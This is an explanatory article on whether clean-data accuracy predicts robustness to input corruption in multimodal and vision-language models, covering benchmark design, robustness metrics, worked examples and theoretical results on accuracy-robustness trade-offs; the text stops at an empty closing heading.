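# Does clean-data accuracy predict robustness to input corruption in multimodal models?

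## Clean accuracy, corruption robustness and the three claims in dispute

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in more than one kind of input, such as images with text, or video with sound. Developers mostly compare these models by clean accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly when its inputs are undamaged. Corruption robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly when the same inputs are noisy, blurred, compressed or partly missing. Researchers disagree about how well clean accuracy predicts corruption robustness, partly because they treat several claims as one.

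The question matters because buyers and developers choose models by their clean scores and then use them on imperfect inputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, presents its models in tables of ordinary benchmark results. On MMMU-Pro, a test of professional-level questions about images, the largest model scores 76.9 and the smallest 44.2. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) notes that developers are building such models into driving systems, medical diagnosis and document processing, where poor light, rain and compression are common.

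### How a vision-language model processes an image

Much of the evidence concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which answer in text about an image and a written prompt. Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on many images, divides the picture into small squares called patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A connector converts those lists into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer based on the visual tokens and the prompt. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which the connector also merges every two-by-two block of visual features into one token. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an older Google model, divides an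 image 896 pixels on a side into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 tokens, so each token represents a square of roughly 56 by 56 pixels.

Image corruption therefore affects the language model only through the encoder's output. The prompt is not corrupted, and its wording sometimes reveals the answer, so a VLM can keep part of its score even when the image is useless.

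Not every multimodal model has this structure. Some have no separate encoder and feed raw patches almost directly into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, still describe the encoder-based design as the usual one, but the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder for images or sound. An image-text encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, maps images and captions into one mathematical space, where matching pairs lie close together. It classifies a photograph by finding the nearest caption and generates no text. Models that handle sound usually have an audio encoder as well, which in the smallest Gemma 4 models works on 40-millisecond slices.

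### What counts as corruption

Corruption here means damage to an input that nobody has optimised against the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) ties most of its examples of image corruption to a physical or technical cause. Low light produces grainy noise, bit errors produce stray coloured pixels, a fast-moving camera blurs the scene, frost forms on a lens, and JPEG compression leaves blocky artefacts.

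Text and sound have their own kinds of corruption. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) covers 23 corruptions for text, 29 for images and 16 for speech. The text corruptions include typos from hitting a neighbouring key, characters misread by a scanner, and deleted words. The speech corruptions include MP3 compression, clipping (distortion when a recording is too loud for the equipment) and masks that silence part of the recording. Outside the laboratory, familiar speech corruptions include street noise, background chatter and wind.

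Muting a second of audio or covering a corner of an image counts as corruption, but removing the whole image or soundtrack is a different test. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modality Fault Lines* that removal changes the task, whereas the common situation in practice is a channel that is degraded but that a person could still understand.

Researchers also study several other problems under the name of robustness, and results about one of them need not carry over to corruption.

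Adversarial perturbation causes the most confusion. An attacker searches for a small change to the input, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a particular model fail. Corruption robustness is a model's average performance on inputs damaged in ways that don't depend on the model, while adversarial robustness is its performance under the worst change within a fixed size limit. A model can therefore perform well on foggy or grainy images and still fail under attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that "robustness" in many papers refers only to the adversarial kind, so a claim like "robustness reduces accuracy" needs checking before anyone applies it to blurry photographs.

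Wrong labels in training data are also distinct from input corruption. If an annotator marks a wolf as a dog, the photograph may be perfect, but the label is wrong and harms the model during training. Corruption, as discussed here, affects the inputs a model receives after training and doesn't change the correct answer.

Models also face natural shifts, where the inputs are undamaged but come from somewhere new. In a standard example, ecologists train a model on photographs from some wildlife cameras and then use it at other sites, where the lighting, camera angle, background and vegetation all differ (*WILDS*, 2020). In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained CLIP with an added adapter (a small trainable component) on African wildlife photographs. It reached 84.77% accuracy on African images and 16.17% on American ones. That fall of more than 68 points reflects several differences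 between the two collections, including species and scenery. A corruption test makes the cause of a fall clearer, because it compares a model's answers on the same items before and after damage.

That control makes the tests less realistic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes in the pixels was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. So a good result on corrupted images is evidence about how a model handles noise, blur and compression, but it does not establish that the model will work well in new places.

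### How researchers build a corruption benchmark

Most corruption benchmarks follow a recipe that Hendrycks and Dietterich set out with ImageNet-C. They started with the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had long used to measure clean accuracy. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each program runs at five levels of severity, from barely visible damage to nearly unrecognisable images, which makes 75 versions of the test. Where they could, they varied the corruption randomly within a level, so that no two images have the same fog.

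The corrupted images keep their original labels, so the correct answer for a photograph of a frog under heavy noise is still "frog". The tester runs an existing model on the clean images and on all 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because doing so would make a model look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions, one for each group, for checking progress during development.

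The comparison yields two basic numbers. Clean accuracy, C, is the share of correct answers on the undamaged inputs. Corrupted accuracy, R, is the share of correct answers on the same items after corruption, for one setting or as an average over many. Subtracting R from C gives the drop, in percentage points. Dividing the drop by C gives the relative drop, the fraction of its original score that the model has lost. (Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves use a more elaborate score, which scales each error rate by that of an older network.)

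Saxena and colleagues applied this method to VLMs. They tested 11 models on 42 corruptions at three severities, plus seven on-or-off changes such as flipping the image, for 133 settings in all. They changed only the image, keeping the prompt and answer format fixed, and used a program to extract the chosen option from each reply. To limit the number of runs, they used a fifth of each question set, which left 532 questions from MMMU-Pro. One percentage point on that set is about five questions, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

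Their results also show that severity levels are not comparable across types of corruption. On MMBench, a broad test of visual perception and reasoning, glass blur at its lowest setting lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6, even though the blurred picture looks nearly normal to a person and the dark one does not. The levels rank visible damage within a single type of corruption, and even there the models' scores do not always follow the ranking. A benchmark's average across types therefore depends on which corruptions its designers happened to include.

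Keeping the answers fixed is a problem when damage removes the evidence that a question depends on, because a wrong answer then doesn't reflect a weakness in the model. Kang and colleagues tried to guard against this in a test with text, images or video, and sound. A team of annotators judged 19,944 damaged images and audio clips and kept the 16,049 (80.5%) that a person could still interpret. The corrupted text skipped this check on the grounds that it was readable by construction, which is an optimistic assumption when the corruption deletes words. A person may also be able to interpret an image or clip but not answer the question from it.

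Zhang and colleagues measured self-consistency, which is how closely a model's output for a damaged input matches either the clean original or the model's output for the clean version. This doesn't require an answer key, so they could test captioning and speech generation, where there is no single right answer. But they acknowledge that a model that always writes poor captions can score well when its outputs are compared only with each other. Self-consistency indicates how stable a model's outputs are, but it can't replace R.

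### The ranking, degradation and trade-off claims

With C and R in hand, the dispute separates into three claims.

The ranking claim is that models with higher clean accuracy also have higher accuracy on corrupted inputs. If it holds, someone choosing a model for corrupted inputs can pick the one with the highest clean accuracy.

The degradation claim is that models with higher clean accuracy lose less accuracy when their inputs are corrupted. People tend to mean this when they say that a strong model is also robust.

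The trade-off claim is a causal one, that changing a model to raise one of the two accuracies tends to lower the other.

The ranking claim can hold while the degradation claim fails. Suppose model A scores 90% on clean inputs and 80% on corrupted ones, while model B scores 70% and 65%. A is more accurate in both conditions, so the clean ranking holds. But A drops 10 points and B only 5. A's relative drop is also larger, at about 11% of its clean score compared with about 7% for B. A buyer would still do better with A, but an engineer would be wrong to assume that its higher clean score made it less sensitive to corruption.

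If A starts higher than B and loses fewer points, A must also finish higher. The degradation claim is therefore stronger than the ranking claim, so evidence for the ranking claim is not enough to establish it.

Real results can resemble the invented pair. On a chemistry set in *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions with corrupted images, corruption lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 87.23% to 84.18% and that of the much smaller InternVL2.5-8B from 85.11% to 84.04%. The larger model stayed slightly ahead but lost nearly three times as many points.

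Published findings are hard to interpret when these claims are mixed up. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MMRobust-Bench, as finding only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. If "robustness" there means the size of the drop, the finding counts against the degradation claim but not the ranking claim. If it means accuracy on corrupted inputs, then a clean-accuracy leaderboard is a poor guide to which model will handle corruption best. The same distinction mattered in 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich asked whether progress in computer vision had come "at the expense of robustness". They found that newer networks did better on corrupted images, but mostly because they did better on images in general.

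The trade-off claim needs a different kind of evidence altogether, because existing models differ in too many ways at once. Two VLMs from rival companies will have different encoders, language models, training data, sizes and image resolutions. Any of these could move clean and corrupted accuracy together and hide a trade-off underneath. Suppose the makers of A and B each fine-tune their model, that is, train it further, on a collection of pristine images:

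| Invented model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| A after fine-tuning | 92% | 77% |
| B | 70% | 65% |
| B after fine-tuning | 72% | 61% |

Both makers have raised clean accuracy by giving up accuracy on corrupted inputs. But plotting all four models on one chart will show a strong upward trend, because every version of A is far ahead of B on both measures, perhaps thanks to more training data. A chart can also appear to show a trade-off that no company faced, if the companies with the best clean scores happen to use encoders that handle blur badly.

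The remedy is to change one thing and hold everything else fixed. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) does this for a related question, swapping only the vision encoder and keeping the rest of the VLM pipeline identical. This still leaves some doubt, because each encoder has its own training history. A tighter test would make one change to a single model, such as further training on blurred pictures, and measure C and R before and after. If both rose, that would refute a strict trade-off, but refuting a tendency would take many such experiments with different kinds of change.

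## How the choice of robustness measure changes the answer

Most published comparisons run existing models on clean and corrupted inputs and give each model a robustness score. Some scores rank highest the model with the most correct answers on corrupted inputs, while others rank highest the model whose accuracy changed least, even if that model is mediocre. Two researchers with identical measurements can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether models with higher clean accuracy are more robust.

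The simplest robustness scores can be calculated from just clean accuracy, C, and corrupted accuracy, R. R is itself a score, relevant to the ranking claim. The drop, C − R, and the relative drop, (C − R)/C, are relevant to the degradation claim, and they can give different answers.

### What a line through the models implies

Plot each model as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and corrupted accuracy on the vertical one. Suppose the points lie close to a straight line:

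R = a + bC

The slope, b, is the number of extra points of corrupted accuracy that come with each extra point of clean accuracy. The intercept, a, is where the line would meet the vertical axis. Subtracting R from C gives the drop:

C − R = (1 − b)C − a

Each extra point of clean accuracy therefore adds 1 − b points to the drop, which leaves these possibilities:

| Slope | Corrupted accuracy of better clean models | Drop of better clean models |
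|---|---|---|
| b below 0 | Lower | Larger |
| b between 0 and 1 | Higher | Larger |
| b equal to 1 | Higher | The same |
| b above 1 | Higher | Smaller |

The ranking claim fails outright only when b is zero or negative. The degradation claim, measured in points, holds only when b is above 1. When b is between 0 and 1, models with higher clean accuracy lose more points under corruption but still have higher corrupted accuracy. The invented models A and B from the previous section fall in this range, because A's clean accuracy is 20 points higher than B's and its corrupted accuracy is 15 points higher, which gives a slope of 0.75.

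Dividing the drop by C gives the relative drop, 1 − b − a/C. As C grows, a/C shrinks towards zero, so the relative drop rises with clean accuracy exactly when a is positive and falls exactly when a is negative. The slope b affects the size of the relative drop but not whether it rises or falls with clean accuracy.

The two measures disagree when, for example, a = −0.05 and b = 0.95. A model with 60% clean accuracy falls to 52%, losing 8 points, or 13% of its score. A model with 90% falls to 80.5%, losing 9.5 points, or 11%. The more accurate model loses more points but a smaller share of its score. The opposite disagreement can't occur when corruption lowers accuracy, because it would require a positive a and a b of at least 1, which would put R above C.

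A positive correlation between clean accuracy and the drop therefore means only that the slope b is below 1. If b were 0.9 with little scatter, that correlation would be almost perfect, yet every model with higher clean accuracy would also have higher corrupted accuracy. Choosing the model with the higher clean score would not reduce corrupted accuracy, so the correlation does not show a trade-off. It compares different models and does not measure the effect of changing one.

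*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* uses two hypothetical models to show how far the measures can diverge. Under distribution shift, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the other's from 90% to 76%, so the line between them has a slope of only 0.1. The paper calls the first model more robust because it lost 5 points and the second lost 14, even though the second is still one point more accurate after the shift.

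### A worked example with six models

*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) tested six models that answer written questions about pictures. The models are old now, but the results are few enough to work through by hand. The test used 3,000 images and about 16,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard question set, and applied 14 types of corruption to the images at five severities. An answer earned full credit if at least three human annotators had given it, and partial credit if one or two had.

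ViLT, BLIP and VLE are conventional models for this task. The two LLaVA models pair an image encoder with a chat-style language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters. PNP (Plug-and-Play) writes captions for the picture and passes them to a text-only language model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points | Relative drop | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNP | 64.8% | 44.6% | 20.2 | 31.19% | 57% |
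| ViLT | 71.3% | 65.7% | 5.6 | 7.76% | 20% |
| VLE | 77.1% | 69.3% | 7.8 | 10.17% | 34% |
| BLIP | 78.2% | 71.0% | 7.2 | 9.29% | 33% |
| LLaVA-7B | 78.3% | 71.8% | 6.5 | 8.35% | 30% |
| LLaVA-13B | 79.8% | 72.5% | 7.3 | 9.21% | 36% |

The accuracies and relative drops are published figures. The drop in points and the rise in errors (that drop divided by the clean error rate) are calculated from them.

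Clean and corrupted accuracy rank the six models in the same order, so the ranking claim holds in this sample. But ViLT, second from last on both, has the smallest loss on all three measures of change. LLaVA-13B ranks first on corrupted accuracy, third on relative drop, fourth on the drop in points and fifth on the rise in errors. Ishmam and colleagues conclude that better performance does not necessarily imply higher robustness. This is right if "robustness" means a small change in performance under corruption, but wrong if it means corrupted accuracy.

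The slope is much less stable than the ranking. A least-squares fit to the published figures for all six models gives R = −0.66 + 1.76C. A slope above 1 would mean that better models lose fewer points, and the correlation between clean accuracy and the drop is −0.80. Without PNP, the line becomes R = 0.08 + 0.81C and the correlation changes to +0.75, so better models lose more. Removing ViLT as well raises the slope to 1.15, which reverses the answer again. The result depends too much on which models are included to support a conclusion about the degradation claim.

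The PNP row is also suspect, because its clean and corrupted scores seem to reflect different set-ups rather than fragility. PNP's error rate jumps from 35.2% on clean images to between 57% and 60% at the mildest level of each of the 14 corruptions, then climbs slowly as severity increases. The mildest brightness change raises LLaVA-13B's error rate by a tenth of a point but PNP's by almost 22 points. Ishmam and colleagues list PNP as having 223 million parameters. However, *Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the system, reports only 55.2% accuracy on VQAv2 for the version with a 223-million-parameter language model. The 64.8% accuracy that corresponds to PNP's clean error rate belongs to a version with an 11-billion-parameter language model. Using 55.2% as the clean score lowers the six-model slope to about 1.1. PNP would still lose about 12 points at the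 mildest brightness change, so model size may not fully explain the jump.

In every row, the published averages can be reproduced from the paper's error rates at each severity only if the clean images count as a sixth severity level. Including them makes every drop a sixth smaller than it should be. When the clean images are excluded, the slope is about 1.9 across all six models and still about 0.8 without PNP, so the reversal remains.

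### Composite scores

Ishmam and colleagues also combine five measures into one score, visual robustness error. The first is the rise in error at the mildest severity, divided by the clean error. The second is the gap between a model's highest and lowest error rates, divided by the lowest. The other three are the rate at which error grows with severity, the average error, and the average increase over the clean error. They rescale each measure to between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average, so a lower score is better.

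With equal weights, ViLT ranks first (0.230), followed by LLaVA-7B (0.258), BLIP (0.286), LLaVA-13B (0.290), VLE (0.316) and PNP (0.712). When average error gets a weight of 0.6 and the other four measures get 0.1 each, LLaVA-13B ranks first. ViLT ranks first when any of those four gets the 0.6 instead, and PNP ranks last under every weighting.

This happens because only one of the five measures, average error, which is 100% minus average accuracy, rewards a model for being accurate. The other four reward a model for changing little, and with equal weights they make up 80% of the score. Two of them also divide by the clean or lowest error rate, which penalises accurate models because a 5-point rise is a quarter of a 20% error rate but only a sixth of a 30% one. This arithmetic gives PNP a slightly better score than LLaVA-13B on the gap between highest and lowest error, although PNP makes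 far more mistakes at every severity.

Adjustable weights make sense for a user who knows what conditions to expect. For instance, Ishmam and colleagues suggest emphasising the mildest severity where damage will be slight, and the growth in error where images will get steadily worse. But they also present the changing order of the models as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that developers must manage. That doesn't follow, because the models and their answers stayed the same and only the weights changed.

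### Dividing by another network's errors

Image classification has long used mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. For each type of corruption, the tester adds up a network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 types. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains that the division accounts for differences in difficulty among corruptions. Without it, the hardest types would dominate the average.

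A low mCE means few errors on corrupted images, so a network can have a low mCE just because it classifies images better in general. Relative mCE is meant to remove that advantage. It subtracts the clean error from the corrupted error for both the network and AlexNet, then divides the network's difference by AlexNet's.

One of these scores can also improve while the other worsens. Suppose a reference network has error rates of 40% on clean images and 80% on corrupted ones, while a newer network has 20% and 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 78% of the reference, which is a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is (62 − 20)/(80 − 40), or 105%, which is slightly worse. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, interpreted the relative scores as a decline in robustness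 from AlexNet to the later ResNet networks. The 2019 version describes the change as negligible. Both descriptions are consistent with the finding, mentioned earlier, that newer networks did better on corrupted images.

### Floors, guessing and unused images

Accuracy rarely falls to zero, however bad the image, because a model can still guess and may find clues in the question. This floor can make better models look more fragile even when a corruption affects every model equally.

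Suppose a corruption destroys the evidence for a random share q of the questions and leaves the rest untouched. On the destroyed questions, every model falls to the same floor, F. Corrupted accuracy is then

R = (1 − q)C + qF

This is a straight line with slope 1 − q and a positive intercept, qF. If q is 20% and F is 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, a model with 90% clean accuracy falls to 77% and one with 50% falls to 45%. The stronger model loses 13 points, or 14% of its clean score, and the weaker one loses 5 points, or 10%. Both models handled the damage equally well, but the stronger one lost more because more of its correct answers depended on the evidence.

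If the corruption destroys all the useful information in the input, every model scores F. The slope is then zero, and the drop is C − F, which correlates perfectly with clean accuracy. A benchmark with very severe corruptions will tend towards this result regardless of the models. A slope somewhat below 1 should therefore not count as evidence that the best models are especially fragile.

The remedy is to measure the loss against what the model had to lose:

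share lost = (C − R)/(C − F)

In the example, this correctly gives 20% for both models. Several published measures fit this formula and differ only in the floor F, which the relative drop sets to zero.

*ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a framework for evaluating multimodal models, sets the floor at the accuracy of random guessing. Its score, (R − F)/(C − F), is the share of accuracy above that floor that a model retains, so 1 minus the score is the share lost. The correction matters most for weak models. On four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, a fall from 35% to 30% is a relative drop of 14%, but the model loses half of its accuracy above guessing.

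The formula also gives misleading results when a model's clean accuracy is close to chance. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Shi and colleagues report 35.80% accuracy for random choice and 34.60% for the model Kosmos-2. If corruption lowered Kosmos-2's score to 30%, the formula, which subtracts chance from both scores, would divide −5.8 by −1.2, and the model would appear to have retained almost five times its original ability. A model that starts at or below chance has no measurable ability to lose, so it should be left out.

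For a VLM, random guessing is often too low a baseline, because the model can do better than chance from the prompt alone. Tiong and colleagues found that their text-only question-answering model scored 33.4% on VQAv2 without any captions, even though random guesses would rarely be right on the benchmark's open-ended questions.

Saxena and colleagues therefore use the accuracy that the same model reaches with the image removed. Clean accuracy minus this figure is the visual gain, the part of the score that depends on having the picture. They divide the drop by it to get what they call relative corruption error:

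RCE = drop / visual gain

An RCE of 100% means that the corrupted image is worth no more than a missing one. Above 100%, the model would have done better without it. (The survey mentioned earlier uses almost the same name, with the abbreviation rCE, for the score that divides by a baseline network's degradation. The two are unrelated.)

The choice of floor can change a result several times over. The smallest Qwen3-VL model in the study had 31.5% clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro, whose questions had ten options, and a visual gain of 7.1 points. A drop of 2 points for that model could be any of these:

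| Floor | Accuracy at the floor | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (relative drop) | 0% | 6% |
| Random guessing (the *ChEF* correction) | 10% | 9% |
| Same model without the image (RCE) | 24.4% | 28% |

Visual gain also exposes a flaw in the drop and the relative drop. A model that ignores its image loses nothing when the image is corrupted, so both measures rate it as perfectly robust. They also overstate the robustness of a model that relies heavily on the prompt. The average visual gain in this study was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a 5-point drop would equal about a tenth of the gain on MMBench and two-fifths of the gain on MMMU-Pro. Small drops are weak evidence of robust vision when models can often answer the questions without the image.

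RCE also has problems when the visual gain is small. The same Qwen3-VL model has an average RCE of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, as if corruption helped it. Multiplied by its visual gain, this is about half a percentage point, or two or three questions out of 532. The model has the best RCE of the nine compared on that set, but its mCE is among the worst, at 98.9% of the errors made by the model weakest on clean images. RCE can also look better than it should if a model declines to answer when the image is missing, because its no-image floor is then too low and its visual gain too large. Kang and colleagues' objection that removing an input changes the task also applies to the no-image test.

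### Ceilings and the logit scale

Accuracy can't go above 100%, so models that score close to that on a clean test have almost the same C, even though they can still differ widely in R. A weak link between clean and corrupted accuracy may therefore reflect an easy clean test more than anything about the models.

Percentage points also mean different things at different heights. A fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, from 10 in a hundred to 15. A fall from 60% to 55% raises it by an eighth, from 40 to 45. Statisticians often handle this with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right:

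logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% is 0.46, and a drop from 60% to 55% is 0.20. The same five-point drop therefore counts for more than twice as much when accuracy starts at 90% as when it starts at 60%.

Whether more accurate models seem to degrade less can depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose a corruption lowers every model's accuracy by exactly 1 on the logit scale, so that all the models are equally robust by that measure. In percentage points, a model with 95% clean accuracy loses 8, one with 80% loses 20, one with 60% loses 24, and one with 20% loses 12. On this scale, the more accurate models seem more robust among the top three, but the 60% model seems less robust than the 20% model.

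The better scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a hospital or a bank counting wrong answers, since five extra mistakes per hundred do the same harm whatever the model's starting accuracy. The logit scale is more useful for comparing models with very different starting accuracies, provided their accuracies follow a straight line on that scale.

### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* uses the logit scale to define effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the harder test lies above or below the accuracy expected from its clean score. To calculate it, the researcher takes a reference group of ordinary models, converts their accuracies on the clean and harder tests to logits, fits a straight line, and converts the line back into percentages. This gives a function β(C), the expected accuracy on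 the harder test for a model with clean accuracy C. If the model's actual accuracy on that test is R, its effective robustness is R − β(C).

The trend from the last example, a uniform fall of 1 on the logit scale, predicts corrupted accuracy of about 77% for a model with 90% clean accuracy and 60% for a model with 80%. A model that falls from 80% to 65% therefore has an effective robustness of about +5 points, while one that falls from 90% to 75% has about −2. The first model is more robust relative to its clean accuracy, but it still gives 10 fewer correct answers per hundred corrupted inputs.

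Effective robustness is well suited to finding training methods that improve robustness beyond what higher accuracy alone would predict. It is less suited to judging whether top models are robust, because it subtracts the trend line between clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted data, and that line shows whether more accurate models tend to rank higher on robustness. The reference models scatter around the line, so their effective robustness averages roughly zero whatever its slope.

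Effective robustness also depends on which models are in the reference group. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* fits the line only to models that had no special robustness training and no training data beyond the standard ImageNet set. VLMs have no obvious reference group because developers train them on different mixtures of data. A VLM could have positive effective robustness relative to one group and negative relative to another.

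A straight line may not fit at all. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that one network misclassified, weaker networks all score close to chance, and the trend bends sharply at that network's accuracy. The logit transformation accounts for the limits at 0% and 100%, but not for a floor between them.

Effective robustness can rise even when a change lowers a model's accuracy on both clean and corrupted data. Suppose a model on the trend has 90% clean and 77% corrupted accuracy, and a developer's change lowers these to 80% and 70%. Its effective robustness rises from zero to about +10 points. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* pairs effective robustness with relative robustness, which is the altered model's accuracy on the harder test minus the original's. In this example, relative robustness is −7 points. (This is a different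 measure from the relative drop.) Anyone testing the trade-off claim needs this kind of before-and-after figure, together with the change in clean accuracy.

### Few models and small tests

Sampling error in C and R affects all of these measures, and subtracting or dividing tends to magnify it. Saxena and colleagues used 869 MMBench questions, so a clean score of 88% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The clean scores of the nine models in their main comparison span only 5.4 points, so some of the apparent order may be due to chance.

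Testing a model on the same questions before and after corruption gives a more precise estimate of the drop in accuracy than using two separate sets. Suppose a model answers 532 questions, and corruption turns 10% of its answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points. With two separate sets of 532 questions, the margin would be nearly 6 points. Even when the questions are the same, a test of this size can't reliably distinguish a 4-point drop from a 6-point drop.

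Testing on more questions doesn't make up for having few models. The 16,000 questions in the six-model study are enough to estimate each accuracy to within about a point, but the slope still varies between 0.8 and 1.8. The agreement in ranking is also slightly less impressive than it looks, because BLIP and LLaVA-7B are only a tenth of a point apart on clean images. Models from the same family add less information than the same number of unrelated models would, since they often share an encoder and much of their training data.

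Sampling error alone can also produce a positive correlation between clean accuracy (C) and the drop (C − R), because C appears in both quantities. Two identical models might have true accuracies of 80% on clean inputs and 70% on corrupted ones. If one scores 82% on the clean test by chance, it will appear both more accurate and more affected by corruption, with a drop of 12 points instead of 10. Because the corrupted test reuses the same questions, some of the luck carries over and cancels out, but not all of it. A researcher can avoid this problem by using half of the questions to measure clean accuracy and the other half to measure the drop.

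## What theory says about an unavoidable trade-off

If the trade-off between clean-data accuracy and robustness followed from mathematics, no training method could eliminate it. Researchers have proved theorems both for and against an unavoidable trade-off, but most of these concern adversarial attacks, and some of the conclusions change when the corruption is random.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

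*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off. The argument uses an invented classification task that is simple enough to analyse completely. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numerical features. The first feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are only weakly correlated with the label. Each is y times a small number η, plus random noise with variance 1.

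With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. The first feature alone can't predict the label with more than 95% accuracy, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely heavily on the weak ones.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, shifting each weak feature by that much against the label makes the weak features look like a sample from the other class. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls to 0.1%. The first feature still predicts the label as well as before, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

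Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this problem. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

When p is 95%, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

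The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the first feature and the weak features disagree. About 5% of clean inputs are like this, and in nearly all of them the weak features are right. Under attack, about 95% of inputs show the same disagreement, but there the first feature is right. The classifier has no way to distinguish the two cases, so relying on the first feature gains at most 19 correct answers under attack for each one lost on clean inputs. More training data would not help, since the limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact distribution.

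### Well-separated classes

In this task the classes overlap, so identical inputs can have different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in standard image collections do not overlap. They call a collection r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

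For r-separated data, where examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, they prove that a classifier exists that makes no errors on clean inputs or on inputs altered by up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If someone alters a picture of a frog by less than r, the altered picture is still less than r from the frog class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "frog".

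Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four collections, setting aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images:

| Collection | Typical attack size in experiments | Smallest distance between classes (2r) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

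In every dataset, the attack is smaller than half the distance between classes, so the theorem applies to these images. The task that Tsipras and colleagues invented does not meet this condition, because its noise has no upper limit and its first feature sometimes has the wrong sign.

The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing the full extent of each class, which no finite training set supplies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only particular images, not everything a class might contain, and that standard collections include few dogs that look like cats. They attribute the trade-off that developers see in practice to training methods that generalise poorly or leave the classifier too sensitive to small changes.

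A bound in Bahmani (2024), *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, helps reconcile the two results. For any classifier, the clean error rate plus the error rate under attack is at least the share of inputs that an attacker could push across a decision boundary. A trade-off is therefore unavoidable when every accurate classifier has many inputs near its boundaries. This is true of the invented task, but on the four image collections at least one accurate classifier has boundaries too far from the inputs for an attacker to push them across.

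Overlapping classes don't always force a large sacrifice either. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that, for classifiers whose boundaries can take any shape, the best boundary under attack lies close to the best boundary for clean inputs. For an attack of size ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with earlier impossibility results for classifiers that were too simple. They include the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues among these, although it covers all classifiers.

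The two theorems don't contradict each other, because Morris and colleagues assume that the data vary continuously, while the first feature in the invented task takes only two values. Their result is also of limited use for images, because the constant in the smooth case grows with the number of input dimensions, and the number of training examples they require grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

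### From worst-case attacks to random corruption

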